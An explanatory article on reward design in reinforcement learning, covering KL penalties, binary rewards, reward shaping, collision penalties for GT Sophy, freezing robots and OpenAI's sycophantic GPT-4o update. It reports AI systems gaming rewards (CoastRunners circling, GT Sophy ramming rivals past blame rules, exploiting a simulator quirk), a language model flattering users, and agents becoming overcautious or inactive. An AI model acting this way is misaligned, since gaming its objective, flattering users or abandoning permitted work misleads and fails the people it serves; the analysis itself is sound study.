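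The researchers therefore applied the new term only to responses to which the base model assigned a high enough probability, and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They measured the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, but only from 1.53 to 1.33 at β = 0.1. On OPT-1.3B, the largest improvement was from 1.16 to 0.68.

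These are real improvements, but the models were still far from matching the reward model's preferences. The Llama run at β = 1 also had side effects. Average length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, close to the maximum, and the measured variety of the output fell, even though the method rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the model on likely responses. Because the comparison is with a reward model, it doesn't show that the outputs matched actual people's preferences any better.

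### When rewards are only 0 or 1

For mathematics and coding, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that gives 1 to a correct output and 0 to an incorrect one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from a pattern that several groups have reported in models trained this way. After training, a single attempt succeeds more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds goes down, sometimes below the base model's.

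The 51 to 49 argument can't explain this, because all correct outputs get the same reward. Suppose a base model gives five outputs probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct. Any policy that produces only correct outputs gets the maximum reward of 1, whether it mixes them or always produces the same one, so reward alone doesn't favor any of these policies over another.

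A KL penalty preserves the proportions among correct outputs because the formula multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, exp(1/β). As β shrinks, the probability of incorrect outputs approaches zero and the best policy approaches 20%, 44% and 36%. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, since it is the base model with its mistakes removed. So in theory, with 0/1 rewards, a small β removes errors without reducing the variety among correct outputs.

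A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. It can easily memorize one correct output, because it only has to learn which token comes next at each step. To reproduce the right proportions over all correct outputs, it has to coordinate its choices at every step, and for some verifiers no model that writes one token at a time can do this.

If training can't reach the ideal policy, the objective has to rank the imperfect ones. Dymetman compares two policies for the five outputs. The first is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the filtered model's proportions, while the second is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. The second earns 0.05 more reward and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.78 larger, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.06. The smaller β is, the less the objective penalizes the loss of variety.

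Dymetman tested this on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last.

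At β = 0.5, the trained policy gave the sequence (0,0,0) a probability of 37% and spread the rest over many others. At β = 0.2, it gave a combined 97% to (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2), which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave (0,0,0) alone 97%, and at β = 0.01, 99.6%. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six correct sequences that the policy had nearly stopped producing.

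The policy's limits explain why it dropped those six sequences, but not why it went from the remaining three to one. A policy that picks its first token at random and then copies it twice is also correct every time. With suitable probabilities for the first token, that policy stays closer to the base model than one that always produces (0,0,0), so it scores higher on the penalized objective. The learning process must therefore have caused the drop from three sequences to one. Dymetman found a similar collapse at small β, even with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. The steep early gains from being correct pulled that policy toward a single output. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

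The general claim that a small β pushes limited models toward collapse is an unproven prediction from this reasoning. The toy result held across different random base models, but the toy policy can't condition on its first token, which makes it very different from a modern language model.

Dymetman discusses two remedies. One is to measure divergence in the other direction, as KL(filtered model ‖ π), which penalizes a policy for missing correct outputs. The usual direction, KL(π ‖ filtered model), can't serve as a target because it is infinite for any policy that gives an incorrect output a nonzero probability. Dymetman cites experiments in which objectives closer to the reversed form preserved more variety. But preserving variety can reduce accuracy. In the toy problem, the policy with the lowest reversed divergence was correct only 39% of the time.

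The other proposal is to choose a target success rate μ and work out β from it. If the base model succeeds at a rate A, the formula for the best policy gives

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)

For a target of 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, β is infinite, which means no training is needed. A developer who kept β at 0.23 for all three would unknowingly be aiming for about 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Developers can estimate A by running the verifier on a batch of the base model's outputs. The formula assumes that the network can reach the ideal policy, so the actual success rate may differ from the target.

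### When mixing is right at all

Concentration is not always a fault, because the best policy for a single decision with a known best answer can be deterministic. A model that correctly answers 56 to 7 × 8 does not improve by sometimes answering 54. Xiao and colleagues accept this, since they want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

The objection applies even to much of the 51 to 49 case. Suppose each user prefers one of the two answers and the model can't tell which. Always giving the majority's answer pleases 51% of users. Giving each answer as often as users prefer it pleases 0.51² + 0.49², or just over 50%. So mixing can't be justified by saying it pleases more users when each gets one answer.

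It has to come from something that a single decision leaves out. Someone who lets a model try a problem ten times gets nothing from the last nine attempts if they all repeat the first. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that consults a model about whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat one. If the model always names the more popular dish, the chain can't tell a 51% majority from a 90% one. (A model could also just state the percentages, which requires no randomness.)

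*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds a third reason, that many copies of an agent may have the same luck. In the paper's model, each copy chooses between a task action, which completes its assignment, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%, and every copy in a generation faces the same reward. Copies that took the rewarded action produce m copies each, and the others produce none.

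A copy that always takes the task action succeeds 80% of the time. One that takes it with probability 80% succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so an individual copy does worse by mixing. But if every copy always takes the task action, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

Suppose m is 2, and ten generations bring eight task rewards and two conduct rewards. A population that splits 80/20 grows by a factor of 1.6 in each of the eight and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in each of the two, so it ends about 6.9 times as large as it began. A 90/10 split gives a factor of 4.4, and a 50/50 split leaves the size unchanged. In general, if the task action pays off with probability p and a share f of the copies takes it, the long-run growth rate is

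ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = p. Choosing each action as often as it pays off is called probability matching.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If each copy's luck is independent, always taking the task action is best. If luck is shared in half of all generations, the best share of task actions is 88%, and if it is shared in a tenth of them, 97%. The result also requires severe punishment. If copies that wrongly take the task action still leave 10% of their usual offspring, the best share is 89%, and at 20% it is 100%.

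### Three policies and eight learners

Brennan and colleagues then compare three ways of setting f in a simulated environment. The environment has 144 situations that differ in how much is at stake for the task and for the rule. Each stake ranges from 0.25 to 3. People never reward the task action in the 60 situations where the rule stakes are 2 or more. In the other 84, they reward it more often the more the task stakes exceed the rule stakes.

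The task-only policy always takes the task action. It is the best possible policy in a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only task completion, but among people its population lasts 1.6 generations on average.

The fixed linear policy weighs the two stakes:

f = σ(θ_T · task stakes − θ_C · rule stakes)

Here σ is again the S-shaped function. If θ_T is above zero, a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. Even with the best weights for this environment, the policy takes a forbidden action about 29% of the time when the task stakes are 3 and the rule stakes are 2.5. When the task stakes exceed 3.4, it does so more than half the time. Setting θ_T to zero fixes this, but then the policy never takes the task action more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it.

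If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task action in k of them, the learned policy takes that action with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The formula doesn't include the stakes, so raising them can't induce a violation. After 20,000 generations, this policy was giving up about 0.5% of its potential size per generation, compared with about 7% for the fixed linear policy. It did worse than the linear policy at first and needed about nine encounters with each situation to catch up.

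An agent can also lose what it has learned. Suppose people have rewarded its conduct in a situation 100 times, and it then moves to a sandbox. The agent will choose the task action half the time only after 100 sandbox encounters. But an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12 encounters.

The neural-network experiments are the most relevant to collapse. Brennan and colleagues ran eight learners in this environment, five of them small networks. Three networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and chose each action with its predicted probability. The other two learned by REINFORCE, a basic form of RL that makes an action more likely after a reward. Some networks kept training on their whole history (full replay), while others used only the newest observation.

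The predicting network with full replay matched the environment's frequencies very closely, more so than the counting policy did. The REINFORCE networks drifted toward certainty in every situation, with or without replay, and were still getting worse when training ended. In growth terms, they kept only about a third of their potential size per generation. Both kinds of network had the same information, because an agent that knows its action and its reward can infer which action was right. They behaved differently because REINFORCE optimizes for the best result for an individual copy, which in an 80/20 situation means always taking the task action.

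Whether the learning lasted depended on replay. In situations where people never reward the task, predicting networks without replay broke the rule more than 97% of the time after three or four sandbox encounters per situation. The predicting network with full replay broke it 12% of the time after about 21. Replay preserved whatever the network had learned, good or bad, so the REINFORCE network with full replay kept following the rule with certainty.

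Brennan and colleagues caution that their results come from tiny networks and from agents that can't manipulate the people who judge them. Whether language models match probabilities or hold on to learned conduct in this way is an open question, and they propose an experiment to test it. They also note that an agent that matches what its environment rewards will behave badly if the environment rewards bad behavior.

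An 80/20 mix is also a poor substitute for knowing the situation. It hedges against what the agent can't see when it acts, and it is still wrong 32% of the time. An agent that could find out which action was right each time would have no reason to mix, but the agents in this model have only two actions, so they can't ask for clarification or defer to a person.

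## How added rewards and penalties tip agents into recklessness or inaction

In many tasks, an agent gets useful feedback only at the end. A car learning by trial and error to cross a city might make thousands of trips before it first reaches its destination, and a single reward on arrival doesn't show which turns were good. So designers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

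In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on driving agents trained with RL and judged that at least 13 used reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the center of its lane or for passing other vehicles, and one penalized it for changing lanes. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but penalizing lane changes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

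Every added reward or penalty changes the total that the agent maximizes, so it can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, and from the last one it can enter the goal for 100 points. It loses 1 point for every other move. To guide the bicycle, the designer adds 3 points for each move along the row toward the goal. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so going forward and back earns 1 point. With no time limit and no discounting, it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

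In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Klassen's bicycle stops looping if each move away from the goal costs an extra 3 points. The shaping rewards for a round trip then cancel out, and the trip still costs 2 points in ordinary step costs. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward for each move from s to the next state s′:

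F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor for later rewards. The theorem is that a policy is best with this added reward if and only if it is best without it.

To see why, add up the shaping rewards for a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the run continues. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. When runs can end, the designer also has to set the potential of every end state to zero. Otherwise,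 the leftover term could make one ending more attractive than another.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form will make the wrong policy best in at least some environments.

A good potential is an estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with the potentials as its value estimates. The potentials therefore act as a first guess that experience can correct. A bad guess can still slow learning by any amount and steer exploration away from useful states, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many current systems revise their guidance during training,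 according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Most successful robotics work has used simpler shaping without any such guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) describes a case where this worked well. A robot hand was trained with and without a penalty that encouraged it to play only with its fingertips. Its accuracy rose quickly with the penalty, but without it the hand spent much longer exploiting a simulator quirk that let it push its fingertips inside the piano. After about two million episodes, both versions had reached the same accuracy with the same technique.

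The theorem doesn't help a designer who wants to change the agent's best policy. If ramming other cars earns the most reward, it will still earn the most after the designer adds any potential-based term. A penalty meant to stop the ramming, like the collision penalties in GT Sophy's reward, has to change which policy is best, so its size matters.

### The right size for a penalty

Suppose a racing agent gains 1 for each rival it passes and loses c for each collision. Half of the gaps it meets have a 2% risk of collision, and the other half have a 30% risk. The expected reward is 1 − (c × risk) for passing and 0 for staying behind.

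An agent that can't tell the gaps apart has to treat each one as having the average risk, 16%. Passing is then worth 1 − 0.16c, which is positive only when c is below 6.25, so the agent always passes below that value and never passes above it.

In a dangerous gap, passing is worth 1 − 0.3c, where c is the penalty, so an agent that can recognize the gap as dangerous passes only if c is below about 3.3. In a safe gap, passing is worth 1 − 0.02c, so the same agent passes if c is below 50. Any penalty between 3.3 and 50 therefore makes it pass in the safe gaps and stay behind in the dangerous ones.

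| Penalty c | Can't tell gaps apart | Collisions per 100 gaps | Can tell gaps apart | Collisions per 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always passes | 16 | always passes | 16 |
| 6 | always passes | 16 | safe gaps only | 1 |
| 7 | never passes | 0 | safe gaps only | 1 |
| 40 | never passes | 0 | safe gaps only | 1 |
| 60 | never passes | 0 | never passes | 0 |

Suppose the actual harm to the designer from a collision equals the benefit of ten passes. Always passing is then worth −0.6 per gap on average, never passing is worth 0, and passing only in safe gaps is worth 0.4. No penalty can raise the first agent's average above 0. At a penalty of exactly 6.25, passing and not passing have the same expected reward for that agent, so it might pass half the time. It would then pass as often as the selective agent but have eight collisions per 100 gaps instead of one, and its decision would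 be wrong half the time.

Most real agents fall between these two. Suppose a sensor labels each gap "safe" or "dangerous" and is right 80% of the time for both kinds. The risk in a gap labeled safe is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.6%, so passing is worthwhile until c reaches about 13.2.

| Sensor accuracy | Risk if labeled safe | Risk if labeled dangerous | Penalties that make the agent selective |
|---|---|---|---|
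| 50% | 16% | 16% | none |
| 80% | 7.6% | 24.4% | 4.1 to 13.2 |
| 95% | 3.4% | 28.6% | 3.5 to 29.4 |
| 100% | 2% | 30% | 3.3 to 50 |

Better sensing makes the penalty easier to choose and also reduces the mistakes that remain. With the 80% sensor, a fifth of the selective agent's passes are in dangerous gaps, and adjusting c within the range doesn't change that. The two kinds of gap also have to differ enough in risk. If the risks were 10% and 12%, c would have to fall between 8.3 and 10 even with a perfect sensor.

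Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes an older, undated experiment that shows a similar pattern in trained agents. The agents moved around a grid of living patterns and were penalized for side effects. In one task, they had to remove certain patterns. The exact value of the penalty's coefficient made little difference while it was well below 0.35. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell almost to zero, because the agents gave up on the task. In between, both safety and performance were poor.

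In another task, the agents had to reach an exit. On the way they could meet fragile green patterns, which a passing agent usually disrupted, and robust yellow ones, which soon recovered from any damage. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but no setting made the agents reliably avoid the green patterns and go through the yellow ones. The colors differed, so the agents probably had the information they needed but failed to learn how to use it.

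### Circling, quitting and standing still

A famous case of circling comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game that found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But the points were part of the original game, not something OpenAI added, and the team had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race.

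An agent can also overshoot because every step brings a reward or a penalty. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep going as long as possible if every step brings a reward of 1, and to end the episode at once if every step brings a penalty of 1.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same effect in larger tasks, where agents learned their rewards from demonstrations. When the rewards were always positive, the agents kept going until the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Always-negative rewards worked well where only success could end an episode. But in an environment where episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner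 and succeeded less often than agents with more neutral rewards.

A penalty can keep an agent going for too long. In *Motion-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Object Localization* (2026), an agent adjusts a box around an object in an image and receives a bonus, typically 6 at most, when it decides to stop. The researchers tried a penalty based on how far the box departed from its expected motion, but the resulting reward over 15 steps added up to far more than the bonus, so the agent learned never to stop. The penalty also discouraged it from slowing down as it approached the object. When the researchers penalized abrupt changes of direction instead, the average probability of stopping rose from 0.50 to 0.69 over 70 rounds of training.

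In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and agents without an extra safety reward ended up colliding 100% of the time. The paper calls this a failure to learn. The agents may also have learned to collide because the reward included a penalty for every step, and a collision would have stopped those penalties. The researchers then let the arm pass through pillars and penalized it for each step it spent inside one.

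Agents can also respond to a collision penalty in the opposite way, by standing still, as the racing agent did when it pulled over to let everyone pass. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes another example, in which a robot had to press a button and the researchers deliberately set the collision penalty far too high. Agents trained with an existing method called Domino avoided touching anything, so they never pressed the button and earned almost no reward.

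Overcaution can also be less obvious. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) trained a controller to recover a skidding car and steer it around an obstacle. Raising the weight on safety from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered the success rate, and so did halving the weight on progress. The researchers suggest that the heavier safety penalty made the car too cautious to complete the maneuver.

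When an agent stops moving, designers usually add another term to its reward. *Sight Over Site* (2025) gives its inspection robot an extra penalty for staying in a small area for more than three steps in a row. The researchers found this particularly effective at getting the robot moving again, but the penalty is the same whether the robot is stuck or has stopped for a good reason.

### The learning trap

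A reward can favor the right behavior and still produce inaction, because agents start training without skill. Suppose the racing agent's crash penalty is 20. A skilled agent has a 2% risk of crashing in safe gaps, so passing there is worth 0.6. A beginner might crash 20% of the time in the same gaps, which makes passing worth −3. The beginner learns to stay behind, so it gets no more practice at passing. Its estimate stays at −3, even though practice would have raised it to 0.6.

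Step penalties can cause the same problem. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and each step carries a penalty of 0.1, an expert who needs 40 steps scores 6. A beginner who needs 300 scores −20, and would do better to end the episode immediately if it can.

Worry about this trap is an argument for lenient penalties, but the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined were extraordinarily lenient. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then worked out how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to score as well as staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed about 2,000 times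 as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can leave a learner stuck. They suggest setting the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. The racing beginner can start with a penalty of 4, which makes passing in a safe gap worth 0.2. Once practice has cut its risk there below 5%, the designer can raise the penalty to 20 and passing will still have a positive value.

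They also suggest starting with a policy that is already fairly good. The method in *Trajectory First* does this with a preliminary phase that starts the agent among behaviors that earn high rewards. With the same excessive penalty, all of its policies pressed the button, though they earned less than with a normal penalty.

This result also helps explain why the Domino agents did nothing. The excessive penalty made inaction the easiest policy to learn, even though pressing the button still earned more than avoiding it. If agents that start out competent drift back to inaction, the reward itself probably favors inaction, and a better start won't help for long.

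### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Added rewards can also shift a language model's behavior. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

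OpenAI trains its models with a weighted set of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It called its fuller explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the weights, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

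Reward changes that look harmless individually can together reverse an agent's behavior. Suppose the original reward is 0.3 higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.12 toward flattery. The candid answer still scores 0.06 higher after any two changes, but 0.06 lower after all three. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) and a base model that is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy goes from 99.8% candid after two changes to 99.8% flattering after the third.

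None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly to earn good ratings was likely to do well on these, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

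OpenAI fixed the immediate problem by going back to the earlier model, so it didn't have to find a penalty of the right size. A penalty for agreeing with users would pose the same difficulty as the penalty for collisions. Users are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and if a model can't tell which, a large enough penalty will make it contradict them every time.

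## Driving among people: racing agents, crowd robots and robotaxis

A collision penalty is especially hard to set when someone else can cause the collision. Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, shared the track with cars that might brake early, block it or hit it from behind. While trying to teach it racing etiquette, its developers produced some agents that were too timid and others that were too aggressive.

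### Teaching GT Sophy to pass

GT Sophy's main reward was the distance it had covered along the track since its last observation. This made it fast, but Wurman and colleagues found that an agent behind a fast enough opponent learned to follow rather than race, since it could make plenty of progress that way without risking a crash.

So they added a passing reward. For each rival up to 40 meters ahead or 20 meters behind, the agent earned reward for every meter it gained and lost the same amount for every meter it gave up. An agent that let a rival pass and then overtook it again would gain nothing overall, so it couldn't collect reward by going back and forth like Klassen's bicycle. The losses also gave it a reason to defend its position.

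In test races, two teams of four cars shared 39 points, so a score of 19.5 was a tie. Agents trained without the passing reward scored 14.88, compared with 19.73 for the full version.

### Three versions of the collision penalty

The agents in the first tests against expert players had trained with a penalty for any collision, whoever was at fault. According to Sony AI, they sometimes braked when another car was near, or gave way as it approached. The team worried that opponents would learn to exploit this. The agent that pulled off the road to let everyone pass was an exaggerated example, trained with very large penalties to make the effect easy to see.

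Next, the team tried its handwritten rules for estimating blame, because it had too few labeled examples to train a classifier. In every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without triggering a penalty. A little over a week before the first public match, in July 2021, the latest agents raced some of the best players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents rammed cars and blocked so aggressively that, according to the feedback, they would be thrown out of a real event.

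For the match, the team went back to penalizing every collision, but kept that penalty small and added others for worse offenses:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | The agent touches another car, whoever is at fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent runs into a car ahead | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision (one track only) | The agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or collides in a curve without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

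The penalty for any collision closed the loopholes because it covered all contact. The other two let the team punish clear faults heavily without making the agent avoid all contact. The rear-end penalty is 25 times as large for hitting a car while traveling 10 meters per second faster than it as for hitting it while traveling 2 meters per second faster. The team used the third penalty on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a very fast track, after raising the penalty for any collision there made the agent "very timid".

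Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties by removing them. Each altered agent drove ten races of seven laps, in teams of four, against copies of the finished GT Sophy. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough guide to what stewards might punish. They published the results as a scatter plot without exact figures, but it shows that agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed. Stewards and test drivers judged these agents much too unsporting.

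### Why the same kind of penalty stopped causing timidity

Penalizing GT Sophy for collisions that other drivers caused made the early agents timid. The final reward kept this penalty, and Sony AI credits better driving and better training opponents for making the later agents less timid.

Better driving lowers the risk of a collision, so a penalty that deters a beginner from passing, as in the learning trap, may not deter a skilled agent.

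Better information also helps, as it did with the safe and dangerous gaps. In an early version, the agent sensed other cars through as many as two dozen virtual rays, each giving the distance to the nearest car. The agent could miss a car between two rays, and a distance doesn't directly show whether the car ahead is braking. The team then tried dividing the agent's surroundings into a grid, but each cell could describe only one car, and a small movement across a boundary could abruptly change the agent's response. The final version used two lists, one of cars ahead and one of cars behind, ordered from nearest to farthest, with each car's position, velocity and acceleration.

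Larger networks, a better learning algorithm and practice in selected race situations also improved the driving. Sony AI doesn't say how much each change reduced the timidity.

An interactive chart from Sony AI shows the result at one moment of a race, with a rival alongside GT Sophy on a straight. When GT Sophy is moved closer to the rival, driving straight on remains its preferred action, but the estimated value of steering toward the rival drops sharply. The agent avoids causing a collision but mostly tolerates being near another car, as the team wanted. The chart covers only one moment, so it can't establish that the agent behaves this way in other situations.

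A poor choice of training opponents could undo all this. An agent that races only copies of itself never meets a driver who brakes a fraction of a second earlier than it does, so it is likely to run into the back of a human who does. The team therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of the game's built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments. To test this choice, they trained five agents from scratch against the mixture, five against the built-in drivers alone, and five against earlier agents that tended to cause accidents.

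The agents trained on the mixture did best on both team score and collisions. Those that had met only the built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions, because they hadn't learned to deal with other kinds of opponent. Those trained against accident-prone agents had learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they weren't very competitive and kept away even from cars that were safe to race. Sony AI calls this "a kind of 'learned helplessness'". A designer couldn't have predicted from the reward function alone which agents would be too aggressive and which too timid.

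### The two matches

GT Sophy first raced a team of four leading human players on July 2, 2021, and lost 86–70. Its four cars received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty. Its developers then enlarged the network and improved the training and the opponents it trained against. GT Sophy won the rematch on October 21 by 104–52. In the last race that day, stewards gave it two penalties for excessive contact and gave the humans one penalty and two warnings. The penalty counts are small, but GT Sophy seems to have become much more competitive without committing many more fouls.

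Training alone didn't find this balance. The team saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the course, and ran the remaining policies through a set of tests. A committee reviewed the results, and test drivers raced against the finalists and reported how it felt.

The race at Sarthe begins with eight cars accelerating from a standstill into a tight sequence of bends, so the team used a policy that started well for the first 2,100 meters, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car in first place collided with a human driver in those bends and fell to last, though it recovered to win. In a friendly rematch immediately afterward, the starting policy drove the whole race with similar results, so the switch may not have mattered much.

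Some of GT Sophy's remaining faults also look like too much aggression. It passes at the first opportunity on a straight, even if that leaves its rival enough room to pass it back. It also fights to pass an opponent who is about to serve a penalty, when a human might wait for the opponent to slow down. A collision penalty would not correct either habit, because neither requires contact.

### The freezing robot problem

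A robot crossing a crowded room faces a similar choice at walking speed. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a common failure called the freezing robot problem. When the surroundings are complicated enough, the robot's planner (the program that chooses its path) rejects every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. A planner can fail this way without reinforcement learning, just by applying a safety rule to its predictions.

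A typical planner predicts each pedestrian's path separately, estimates the chance of a collision along each path the robot could take, and discards any path that is too risky. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose two people 3 meters apart are walking toward a robot half a meter wide. The robot's estimate of each person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 meters per second, so after t seconds its estimate of their sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3t meters. If the planner stays two standard deviations away from each person, and we ignore the width of their bodies, the usable gap is

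3 − 1.2t meters

The gap is 1.8 meters after one second and 0.6 meters after two, and it closes after two and a half. The planner can't find a way through, although there may be plenty of room when the robot gets there.

More precise predictions work in sparse crowds, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that uncertainty is not the root of the problem. Suppose a group is walking toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the robot knows exactly where each person will go. There is still no gap, so it has to go around them, and if they fill the corridor, it has nowhere to go. People get through crowds like this because others make room for them. The planner doesn't account for this because it treats everyone's path as fixed.

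Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict all the paths together, including the robot's. In the version used by Trautman, Ma and colleagues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, the probability of a set of paths is proportional to

ψ · p(robot's path) · p(person 1's path) · p(person 2's path) · …

Here each p is the probability of a path considered separately, and ψ reduces the probability of sets in which people or the robot come too close together. It is a product with one factor for each pair at each moment:

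1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the pair, h is the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α near 1, the factor is close to 0 when the two would touch and close to 1 when they are far apart. The robot finds the most probable set of paths, takes the next step along its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

For example, this can open up a route when a robot meets one person in a corridor. Considered separately, the robot goes straight with probability 0.9 and the person keeps going with probability 0.8.

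| Robot | Person | Separate probabilities multiplied | ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight | Keeps going | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Goes straight | Steps aside | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Goes around | Keeps going | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Goes around | Steps aside | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

A planner that predicts the person separately calculates an 80% chance of a conflict on the straight path and rejects that path. The joint planner picks the combination with the largest product, in which the robot goes straight and the person steps aside. The predicted chance that the person steps aside if the robot goes straight rises from 20% to 96%.

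This is also the method's weak point, because the 96% comes from an assumption about how strongly people avoid a robot. If they avoid it less than assumed, the robot will be too pushy.

### A robot in a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the idea at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 meters of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, among customers who followed no script. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe. They collected 488 runs with five control methods.

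| Method | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Predicts everyone jointly | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Predicts everyone jointly, with several possible destinations | 21 of 108 (19%) |
| Drives straight, slowing or stopping for people | None |
| Human driver with a remote control | None |

The planner that predicted each person's movements separately was less safe because it was overcautious. It tried to avoid everyone by creeping along the walls, but the robot couldn't move precisely enough to do this safely. The planner that could only drive straight never endangered anyone, but when there were more than 0.55 people per square meter, it stopped moving forward until the crowd thinned.

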